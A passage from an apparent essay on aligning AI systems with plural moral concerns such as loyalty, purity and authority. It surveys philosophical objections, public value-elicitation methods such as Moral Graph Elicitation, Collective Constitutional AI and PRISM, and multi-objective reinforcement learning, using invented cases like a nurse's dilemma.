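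A concern can be useful to a group without being right, since loyalty also helps criminal gangs cooperate. It may not even be useful overall. Gabriel cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who describes how decent people come into conflict because their groups hold different common-sense moralities. Defenders of the binding concerns can still appeal to uncertainty. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any single current theory captures the whole truth about morality, and if so, giving these concerns no weight would be rash. But uncertainty about a concern is a reason to keep considering it, and a system can do that without pressing the concern on users who reject it.

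### Disgust and the origins of intuitions

Debunking arguments try to undermine a moral belief by explaining where it comes from. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers one against disgust, the emotion most closely associated with purity. She told Sanchez in *Discussing Disgust* that anger involves the thought that someone has done harm, so a mother angry about her child's murder can give reasons that lead others to share her anger. Disgust involves a thought of contamination and a wish not to be an animal. Benatar's review, *Hiding from Humanity*, quotes a passage from Nussbaum's book that attributes "magical ideas of contamination" to disgust. People project this disgust onto groups such as Jews, women, lower castes and gay men, and someone who finds gay men disgusting has no reasons to offer a person who doesn't.

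Nussbaum criticizes Lord Devlin, who held that the law could regulate conduct that disgusted the average citizen even if it harmed no unwilling person. A developer who set an AI system's view of gay couples by a national purity score would likewise be using average opinion directly as the standard.

Sanchez suggested to Nussbaum that widespread disgust might serve some evolved function that nobody can identify. Nussbaum agreed that disgust is a useful guide to sour milk. But she denied that disgust at groups of people is justified by being widespread, since male domination is widespread too and that doesn't justify it. She also rejected disgust at moral faults such as racism. She said disgust makes people want to get away from a problem, and gave the example of fantasising about moving to Finland when American politicians disgust her. Anger, she argued, makes people want to put the problem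 right.

The best reply is that purity involves more than disgust. A family that tends a grandfather's grave, or a Muslim who fasts, may feel reverence without disgust. Sanchez also pointed out that many reasonable views of the good life include the aim of rising above one's animal nature, so a liberal state that dismissed this aim would seem to take sides in a religious dispute. Nussbaum conceded that her book should have faced the problem more directly, and answered that the major religions also teach people to embrace bodily life. Some believers would dispute that account of their faith. Nussbaum's argument about disgust is a strong objection to an AI system that acts on disgust at people, but it gives the system no reason to disrespect a user's fast.

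*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) makes a broader argument that also casts doubt on loyalty and special duties to family. Singer starts with a story Haidt used to show that people may keep a moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say at once that this was wrong. Singer thinks such intuitions are largely left over from evolution. Humans who favoured their relatives and returned favours were more likely to pass on their genes, and in some conditions so were those who made sacrifices for their group. These pressures would have produced feelings of loyalty whether or not loyalty was morally right, so Singer sees no reason to treat the feelings as evidence that it is.

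Singer's main example is the pair of trolley cases, in which most people would divert the trolley to save five lives but would not push someone off a footbridge to save them. Greene's brain-imaging experiments suggested that pushing provokes a stronger emotional response, which Singer explains by noting that our ancestors could kill only at close quarters. He argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and the other became possible only recently. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, similarly argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

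Critics reply that the argument would discredit much of care along with the binding concerns, because compassion for a child drowning in front of us also has an evolutionary history. Singer responds that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one must come from reason, since evolution gave humans no general love of mankind. Critics can then object that his argument rests mainly on his view of which features matter morally, and that the brain scans add little. Singer accepts that Greene's data cannot prove any moral view without further argument.

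Debunking seems most persuasive when an intuition depends on a detail that people consider trivial once they notice it. It is less persuasive when people still endorse a concern after hearing where it came from, as many would with a daughter's duty to her parents. Even a successful debunking argument would count only against acting on a concern oneself, so a doctor who sees no rational basis for a dietary law can still respect a patient who keeps it.

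### Oppression and dissent

Another objection to authority and loyalty is that people with power use them to control or silence others. The woman's parents appeal to authority to decide whom she marries, and the nurse's colleague appeals to loyalty to hide an overdose. Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices even when most of a society supports those practices. Matching each culture's values is not a neutral alternative. Singer observes that if a culture values imposing its ways on others, a cultural relativist has no grounds for telling its members they are mistaken.

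Defenders of teaching AI systems the missing concerns can answer that people misuse every moral concern, including care. A father who locks his daughter in her room may say that he is protecting her. Moral foundations theory describes authority as deference to legitimate authorities, so a system that learned the concern well would also learn its limits. This is a fair answer, but people disagree about which authorities are legitimate, and the powerful usually have more influence over who counts. It may help to consider who is invoking the concern and against whom. A woman can give her parents' wishes as much weight as she likes. If her father asks the assistant how to make her give in, it can take his distress seriously and help him talk to her, but it should not help him hide her passport.

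National averages also create a problem for people who disagree with their own culture. Suppose that 80% of women in a country think a daughter should obey her parents about marriage and 20% disagree. Suppose also that those who disagree are more likely to ask an assistant about defying their parents, say 5% of them compared with 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 women, ten who disagree and eight who agree would ask. An assistant that assumed each woman held the majority view would be wrong about ten of the 18 who asked, even though its estimate of national opinion was accurate.

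Training on pooled judgements can erase dissenters' views even if nobody mentions a country. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of this majoritarian effect within a pool of raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people a harm affects most directly or, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For rules about obedience in marriage, the first option would mean asking daughters. The second would need some limit, because the strongest objector might be a father who cannot tolerate any disobedience.

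The objection about dissenters counts equally against relying on averages and against leaving binding concerns out of a system. A devout woman in a secular country is also a dissenter. An assistant that asked what they cared about would serve both women better.

### Principles that different people could accept

Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair, rather than keep looking for the true morality. He considers three ways to find such principles.

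The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights promote welfare. Human rights would rule out forcing the woman into a marriage, since international law requires the free consent of both spouses, but they don't settle whether she should defy her parents. Gabriel describes a general trade-off in which rights against interference have wide support but give designers limited guidance, while rights to goods and services would give more guidance but have less support.

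Existing codes of AI ethics are another possible source of consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but not on loyalty, purity or respect for authority. The documents came disproportionately from companies and rich countries, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented, so Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus may be premature. For the same reason, the omission of binding concerns doesn't necessarily mean that people who hold them don't want them in AI systems.

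A second approach asks what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects them to want AI that is safe and under human control, and perhaps AI that does most for the worst off. Someone who might turn out to be either the daughter or the father would probably reject both an assistant that enforced obedience and one that treated the father's faith as a prejudice. A believer may object that the veil hides the commitments that make her who she is, and so favours principles that suit individuals detached from such commitments.

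The third approach is for people to vote on principles after public discussion. A real vote can give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot, but it again puts minorities at risk. Gabriel would combine the three approaches, and wants any process to be inclusive, give concrete guidance and account for the possibility that many people are morally mistaken. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a similar combination for the system itself, with stable moral constraints and room for variation between cultures. In the marriage case, the constraints might forbid the system from helping anyone coerce the woman, while it could adapt its advice to her values.

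### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose more specific standards. They would align each AI system with the norms that its stakeholders negotiate for its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant should admit how little it knows about a person's values, not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard, let people's values change without manipulating them, and avoid harming others.

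Under this proposal, a system would act on binding concerns by meeting the duties that come from its own relationships, much as a lawyer's duties come from having a client. A good assistant would not act on the parents' authority over their daughter, because that isn't part of its role. But it would keep her confidence if her father asked what she had written, which is a form of loyalty, and it would follow legitimate instructions.

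Negotiation seems more feasible than agreement on all of morality, since people can accept a rule about confidentiality without ranking every possible outcome. Where they cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system as long as it places few burdens on others. A religious community could then have an assistant that acts on its view of parental authority. That works well for adults who choose it, but less well for a daughter whose family allows her no other assistant, since she may bear most of the burden even though she belongs to the community.

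Wang objects that the norms for a role can conflict, with no common scale for weighing them. Respecting the woman's choice may mean answering only what she asked, while helping her choose well may mean raising a duty to her parents that she hasn't mentioned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this, because the good assistant they describe leaves a hard choice to the person who has to live with it. But the assistant still has to decide what to say, including whether to mention her parents. Wang's objection shows that negotiated norms will not settle every reply. It is not a reason to go back to preferences, which leave the same conflict unresolved and give the woman no stated norm to appeal to if she thinks the assistant has advised her badly.

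## Methods that ask people for values and reasons

Developers who want AI systems to learn a wider range of moral concerns can ask people what matters to them and why. The answers can include reasons, which a choice between two replies doesn't record, and concerns other than harm, which harm labels leave out. But developers still have to decide whom to ask and what about, and those decisions can exclude a concern before anyone answers. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so anyone who selects a few relies on some theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to think of asking about keeping promises under pressure. One way to compare methods is therefore to check whether people could raise a concern that none of the designers thought of.

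### Interviews and values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for finding something more specific than the slogans or single words many people give when asked about their values. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may want a place that is open and that suits an intimate talk. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because it is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

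The first half of the method turns one person's answers into a card:

1. The participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask a chatbot, and writes what the chatbot should consider when it replies.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant in a text chat. It asks what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own or, if they state a rule, what good thing the rule is there to enable. If they get stuck, it asks for a story about their own past or about someone they admire.
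3. GPT-4 condenses the answers into a values card, which has a title, a one-line instruction to the chatbot and a short list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes.
4. If someone else has already produced practically the same card, the participant sees that card instead and rates how well it fits.

The list makes a card much more informative than a single word like "honesty". Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all be called "honesty". One is about admitting how strong the evidence is, another is about wording things so that the listener isn't misled and can answer back, and the third is about speaking in line with one's authentic self. Three people who each hold a different one of these cards might still prefer the same honest reply.

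### Which card is wiser

Cards alone cannot guide an assistant when they conflict, so participants also compare them. The researchers call one card wiser than another in a given context if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other card there. The wiser card might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with further concerns. GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards that might be related this way and writes a story about someone who moves from using one to using the other. Each participant reads three of these stories and judges whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second.

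The night nurse's dilemma could produce a small graph of this kind. Its context is "when a colleague asks you to hide a mistake", and the votes are invented.

```
Shield your colleague
        |
        |   7 of 10 readers see a gain in wisdom
        v
Tell the patient the truth
        |
        |   8 of 10 readers see a gain in wisdom
        v
Stand by your colleague while she tells him
```

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm first developed for web pages. In a common version, an imaginary reader starts at a random card. At each step, she follows an arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, she always jumps. In this graph she would spend about 18% of her time on shielding the colleague, 34% on telling the patient and 47% on standing by the colleague. Telling the patient and standing by the colleague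 have each won one comparison, but standing by the colleague ranks higher because the card it beat had also won a comparison.

The winning card preserves some of the nurse's loyalty, which a straight vote between silence and disclosure could have lost. However, an arrow needs only a majority, so people who think loyalty requires silence can be outvoted here too. Their card stays in the graph, where others can find and read it, whereas a reward model fitted to the same people's picks would contain only a score.

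### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions, which concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows, and the researchers then surveyed the participants about it.

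| What participants said | Share |
|---|---|
| A card merged with other people's represented them well | 95% |
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Their card ended up in a fair position | 89% |
| They gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

The researchers also ran two statement-voting surveys on similar samples of 300 people, and Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant question. These figures are good evidence that people liked the process but weaker evidence that the graph is accurate, since people may appreciate an attentive interview whatever happens to their answers. In an appendix, the researchers treat the 89% in the third row as people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, but someone can think her card lost fairly and still believe it was right.

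One result from the trial suggests that the method can pick up expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these interviews, Informed Autonomy, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This evidence comes from a single card, and the researchers decided what counted as relevant experience. Someone who thought that priests or adopted children had the relevant experience would have tracked different cards.

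Klingefjord and colleagues also report that participants were as likely to select cards written for another question (38.3% of the times they saw one) as cards written for their own (38.2%). They conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are agreeable enough to suit almost anything. None of these figures concern an AI system's behaviour, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph.

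### What the interview can change

An interviewer can steer people's answers, as one published transcript shows. A participant answering the abortion question wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul and that abortion is murder. GPT-4, the interviewer, asked about her own experiences and what she had paid attention to in them. It then produced a card called Religious Adherence, under which the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs, but which does not mention the sacredness of life.

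The participant accepted the card for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate hers. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide the chatbot's conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to train a model that many people use. She agreed in the end, "but only with fellow Christians". The process had turned a claim about what God forbids into one about personal growth, and the top card in that part of the graph was about a person's own relationship with faith and the importance of individual conscience.

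Klingefjord and colleagues regard such changes as a success because they want to find the values beneath ideological statements. The resulting card may also be a better rule for an assistant that serves people of many religions. But the changes result largely from how the designers define a value. They exclude rules and ask what good a rule enables, and for a believer who thinks a command binds because God gave it, there may be no further good to find. Promises raise the same difficulty, since a person who gave her word may feel bound even when keeping it does nobody any good. In another of the designers' examples, "follow the word of the religious leader" is replaced by a card about finding people with more life experience who can offer perspective, so authority becomes a source of advice.

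The word "wiser" introduces a standard of its own. GPT-4 chooses which cards to compare and is instructed to make the move between them look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway participants. They could measure this by giving half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way. If a majority of each half approved of the move they read about, the stories would explain the arrows better than the values do.

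Questions about past choices are meant to tie people's answers to what they do, but the answers are still self-reports. The Christian participant recalled that she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, although she was already a Christian. She now thinks that choice would have been wrong. Her conduct then would have been a poor guide to her present values, so when past conduct conflicts with the values someone states, the conduct isn't always more trustworthy.

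### Rules that the public writes and votes on

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults for rules that an AI assistant should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. On a website called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on.

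The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by principles Anthropic already used. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, leaving 275. They tried to reword clumsy statements before resorting to deletion, which gave people who write badly a better chance of having their views included. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a list of principles cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything.

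To choose among the 275, the researchers had software sort participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then got a consensus score:

consensus = (chance that a member of group A agrees) × (chance that a member of group B agrees)

Suppose that group A contains 65% of the participants and group B contains the other 35%. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B support a statement, about 86% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group support has the same overall support but a score of 0.74. Only the second statement would meet the cutoff of 0.723, which Huang and colleagues chose because it gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

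*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly answers that objection, since a large group cannot impose a statement that a smaller group rejects. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If a religious minority makes up 5% of each of two detected groups, and everyone else agrees with a statement that the minority finds offensive, the score is still 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90.

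The score also removes statements on which the groups disagree, including one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights and one that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The final constitution has no principle for choosing between the two. Vague statements win agreement more easily, and one principle that passed is simply to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

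### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, wanted responses to be accessible to people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's version includes respect for people's families and avoiding offence to non-Western cultural traditions. The public version includes neither, although one of the 21 starting statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives.

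Neither document mentions loyalty, purity or keeping promises. This is weak evidence about what the participants value, because they were asked to write rules for a chatbot. Someone who would never betray a friend may not think to ask a chatbot to be loyal, or to take loyalty seriously when it gives advice. If the website had asked what a chatbot should tell a nurse whose colleague begs them to keep quiet, many participants might have mentioned loyalty.

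Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using a public constitution and the other Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. Anthropic's model did slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

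The public model's answers to political survey questions matched American opinion less well than the other model's, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. If so, the people who were asked how an assistant should behave did not want it to share their views, and a developer who measured success by the match with public opinion would have rated the model worse for following their wishes.

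It is less clear how closely the model follows any one principle. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model complied, which fits a public principle in favour of the least scary response. But the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle in it. The participants also did not rank their principles, so they gave the model no guidance on how to settle conflicts, such as those between honesty and kindness.

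### Ratings that come with a person attached

Developers can keep more of people's reasons in ordinary preference data by recording who the raters are and letting them explain. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first completed a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They also rated how important it was to them that a model be factual, creative and safe, among other qualities.

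Each participant then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 language models. Two could be about anything, two had to involve something important to the participant, and two had to involve something that people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated possible reasons for their choice and wrote an average of 29 words on what an ideal exchange would have been like.

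This design captures several things that are lost when developers pool anonymous choices. An identifier links each rating to a person, so a developer can check whether a split comes from two groups with different convictions or from people who can't decide. The slider records how much better one answer is than another, although one person's 80 may be another's 60. Because participants choose the topic, a woman worried about her grandfather's grave can bring it up even if no researcher thought to ask about it.

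Participants have less freedom in how they give their reasons. The list they rate includes general items, such as whether the response reflected their values, but has none for specific values. A daughter who preferred a reply because it respected her father would have to say so in the written comments, which a developer who trained only on the scores would not use.

In PRISM, what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for judging particular replies after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may have contributed. Someone who rates creativity highly may not want much of it in an answer about a tax form. Participants also disagreed about how far a model should reflect their values. Their ratings for this averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely, while factuality, fluency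 and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to resemble each country's population, and balanced the other participants across regions. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The number of countries therefore overstates the range of moral views. A Moroccan who takes paid surveys in English may differ a great deal from her neighbours, and she might not find an English word for what matters most to her.

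### Lists that a model proposes

A quicker approach is to have a language model propose the considerations and let people correct it. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took 31,000 situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, the model that predicts moral verdicts, and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each. GPT-4 also explained each entry and marked whether it supported the act, opposed it or could do either. For example, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings sets honesty against the friend's well-being. This produced about 218,000 entries, or seven per situation.

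Duties have a category of their own here, which gives promises and obligations to particular people a natural place. An entry can be as specific as a duty to maintain a professional relationship with one's boss. In the smaller model that the researchers trained on these lists, each entry also gets a relevance score and a direction, which the researchers can combine into a verdict:

verdict = sum over all entries of (relevance × direction)

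Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −1, and the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a direction of +1. The verdict on the lie is then −0.1. An act to which no value applies would also score about zero, but a user can tell the two cases apart from the list, which has two strong, opposing values for the lie and none for the other act. A user who thinks a value doesn't matter can set its weight to zero and see how the verdict changes.

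People then checked a tenth of the entries, and all three annotators approved of 91% of them. When asked if anything was missing, they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. In a further check, 613 annotators from varied backgrounds judged entries for 100 situations, and the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups.

The rate of suggestions may be low because the lists are nearly complete, or because people who have just read seven sensible considerations find it hard to think of an eighth. The researchers could test the second explanation by deleting an obviously relevant entry from some of the lists and counting how many annotators noticed. If few did, the 0.35% rate would be weak evidence that the lists are complete. All the annotators in the study of demographic groups were in the US, so a concern important elsewhere could be missing from GPT-4's list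 without any of them noticing. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the lists may be limited to the values of majority groups.

They also checked the entries against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches for 40 of its 41 rights. This is a useful test of the rights category, but the Declaration is among the best-known documents in the world. Testing the lists of duties against what families in Tehran or Seoul say they owe one another would be harder and more informative.

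### Deliberation with a machine as mediator

None of these methods lets participants discuss their reasons with each other. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation would produce a more reflective public voice than separate statements and votes. However, confident and articulate people tend to dominate discussions.

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaces the open conversation with written exchanges. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members rank and criticise the leading drafts, and the language model uses their responses to revise the group's statement. In trials with British participants, people generally preferred the machine's statements to those of human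 mediators.

Writing in private helps people who would be talked over in a meeting, but those who write fuller opinions still give the model more information. Participants can raise an unexpected concern in their opinions and again in their criticisms. Whether it is kept depends on the aim of the exercise, since a statement that the whole group can accept is unlikely to include a duty that only one member feels. For developers who want to learn the range of people's concerns, the individual opinions and criticisms may be more useful than the agreed statement.

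### Following one concern through the methods

Suppose a woman believes she owes it to her dead grandfather to look after his grave, and nobody designing the study has thought about duties to the dead. Her concern could enter at one stage and be lost at another, and those stages differ from method to method.

| Method | How she could raise it | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | By mentioning it when the interviewer asks about her past choices | GPT-4 turns it into a card about family memories, or the card loses its comparisons |
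| Collective Constitutional AI | By submitting a statement about respect for the dead | Moderators judge it irrelevant to a chatbot, or one group of voters is indifferent |
| PRISM | By starting a conversation about the grave | Developers train on her scores and ignore her comments |
| Value Kaleidoscope | By adding a duty that she finds missing from a list | No situation involves a grave, or she accepts the list as it is |
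| Habermas Machine | By including it in her written opinion | The question has nothing to do with burial, or the group's statement leaves it out |

PRISM gives her the most freedom at the start, because she chooses the subject. Collective Constitutional AI also lets her propose something new, but her proposal has to make sense as a rule for a chatbot. In Moral Graph Elicitation, whether she raises her concern depends heavily on the opening question. Its three questions, about abortion, homework and a riot, are unlikely to remind anyone of a grave. Adding more kinds of question would help more than adding participants, and participants could supply the questions themselves.

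### Beginning with a community's own words

Both Moral Graph Elicitation and Collective Constitutional AI had their first trials in the US. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their interviews would work in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more explanation, more time for deliberation, and language and presentation that fit local norms. These changes would make it easier for people to answer, but outsiders would still choose the questions.

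The psychologists who included *qeirat*, or protectiveness towards one's family and country, in their account of Iranian morality went further, because they built that account from Iranians' own ideas. AI developers could do the same. They would first ask people, in their own language, which conduct they admire or condemn and which family conflicts they find hard. Local researchers would group the answers under the words that people had used. Developers would wait until then to write the labels, cards or rating scales that a model learns from. A structured format such as a values card could still be useful at that stage, as long as it had room for a rule or a duty that serves no further purpose.

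Working with a community raises the question of who speaks for it. If developers invite recognised leaders to describe *qeirat*, they may hear mostly from men who benefit from it, and a daughter may not criticise it in front of her brother. Separate, private interviews would give her a better chance to speak. Recording who holds each view would also help, provided that nobody in her family could trace her answers back to her.

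## Training models that keep several values apart

Interviews and surveys can record loyalty, care and promises separately, but a developer who then trains a model on one overall score mixes them together. This happens even if the model predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number, as in distributional preference learning. Developers can instead keep a separate score for each concern, or train a model to represent several points of view. Researchers have tried both, mostly in small simulations and on survey-style questions.

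### Rewards with several components

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action earns a single number. A multi-objective Markov decision process replaces that number with a list. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, define such a process by six parts:

⟨S, A, p, r, μ₀, γ⟩

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions. The function p gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward r(s, a) is a vector, meaning a list of numbers, with one entry for each objective. A policy π, or rule for choosing actions, therefore has a list of expected totals:

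J(π) = expected value of [r(s₀, a₀) + γ × r(s₁, a₁) + γ² × r(s₂, a₂) + …]

The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy can equal on every objective and beat on at least one.

Choosing among the policies on the front requires a further rule. Suppose the night nurse promised her colleague silence before she heard about the overdose, and an assistant scores three possible actions from 0 to 10. These scores are invented.

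| Action | Care | Loyalty | Promise-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient tonight | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Persuade the colleague to tell him in the morning, and stand by her | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Keep quiet | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Each action scores highest on one concern, so all three are on the Pareto front. Three common rules choose differently:

- A weighted sum with equal weights gives totals of 11, 18 and 17, so it selects persuading the colleague.
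- A lexical order compares actions on the most important concern and considers the next one only to break a tie. With care first, it selects telling the patient.
- A constraint sets a minimum for one concern and then maximises another. If promise-keeping must score at least 8 and the aim is otherwise to maximise care, only silence is left.

The weighted sum depends on the units. If someone scored care out of 100 and left the other scales unchanged, the totals would be 92, 72 and 26, and the rule would select telling the patient instead. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that moral objectives usually have no common scale, which leaves the choice from the Pareto front undetermined.

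The lexical order and the constraint would select the same actions as before, because neither adds care to loyalty, but they have other weaknesses. Learned decimal scores almost never tie, so loyalty would hardly ever affect the choice under a lexical order that puts care first. The constraint's result depends on its threshold. Lowering the minimum for promise-keeping from 8 to 4 would allow persuasion, which would then be selected because it has the highest care score of the permitted actions. Requiring at least 5 for care as well as 8 for promise-keeping would rule out all three actions.

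A weighted sum can also fail to select a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose we ignore loyalty, and persuading the colleague scores only 4 on care and 4 on promise-keeping. Neither telling the patient nor keeping quiet beats it on both. But if care has a weight of w and promise-keeping has a weight of 1 − w, telling scores 9w and silence scores 10 − 9w, so at least one of them always scores 5 or more, while persuading always scores 4. Tossing a coin between telling and silence would average 5 on both concerns, so a method that compares expected totals ranks the coin toss above the compromise, though the patient and the colleague might disagree with that ranking.

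### Learning the norms and then the trade-off

Peschl and colleagues wanted to learn the components of the reward as well as the weights. They take example behaviour from several experts and fit a separate reward to each expert's examples, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. They then search for weights:

1. They treat all non-negative weights up to a certain size as equally likely, and train the system on the average.
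2. They show one expert two stretches of the system's behaviour and ask which is better.
3. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the weighted sums, which makes weights that predicted the answer more likely and other weights less likely.
4. They train the system on the new average and ask again, choosing pairs that should rule out many weights whichever way the expert answers.

In one simulation by Peschl and colleagues, six lost people stood on a small grid with a fire extinguisher in the corner. The system had a built-in reward only for time spent at the extinguisher and learned the norm of rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 time steps at the extinguisher. A single reward model of the kind Christiano and colleagues used saved 5.62 people after 1,000 comparisons but spent only about 12 steps at the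 extinguisher. The conditions were not quite equal, because the single model had neither the demonstrations nor the built-in reward and was allowed more comparisons for that reason.

Another simulation better shows which norms the system keeps. One set of demonstrations showed an agent helping people, another showed it cleaning dirty tiles, and in both it avoided breaking vases. The researchers then simulated a hostile expert who always preferred the behaviour that broke more vases. The system still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards favoured avoiding vases and no non-negative weighting of the two could reverse that.

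A norm that all the demonstrators share can therefore survive even if the single expert who answers the comparisons opposes it. If only one group demonstrates a norm, it gets its own component, but the expert can push that component's weight towards zero. MORAL also combines its components by a weighted sum, so it cannot reach compromises that no set of weights would select. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

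MORAL is hard to compare with competing methods. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research published before January 2024 and found that multi-objective rewards were popular, but few teams had used the same test problems. The problems ranged from sharing water among communities to playing Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. Most teams compared their method with a system that had no ethical component.

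### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the same steps in a model of how people make decisions. In the evaluation stage, a person judges the options by several distinct concepts, such as loyalty and kindness. In the commensuration stage, she weighs these judgements against one another as far as the situation allows, which may leave some options unranked. In the decision stage, she acts on whatever ranking she has. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is one way to build such a model. The components of the reward serve as the evaluations, and a lexical order or a constraint serves as the method of commensuration.

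Separating evaluation from commensuration matters when a system tries to learn from what someone did. Suppose the patient asks what happened and the nurse tells him. She may have thought that silence would not be real loyalty, which is an evaluation. Or she may have thought that loyalty counts for less once a patient asks, which is a matter of commensuration. If he had never asked, she might have kept quiet only in the second case.

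Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a description of human decisions, not as a design for AI systems. They add that people often act from habit without going through every stage. They suggest recovering the evaluations behind a decision by combining the model with what language models have learned about words such as "helpful", but this is still a research proposal.

### Reasons as rules

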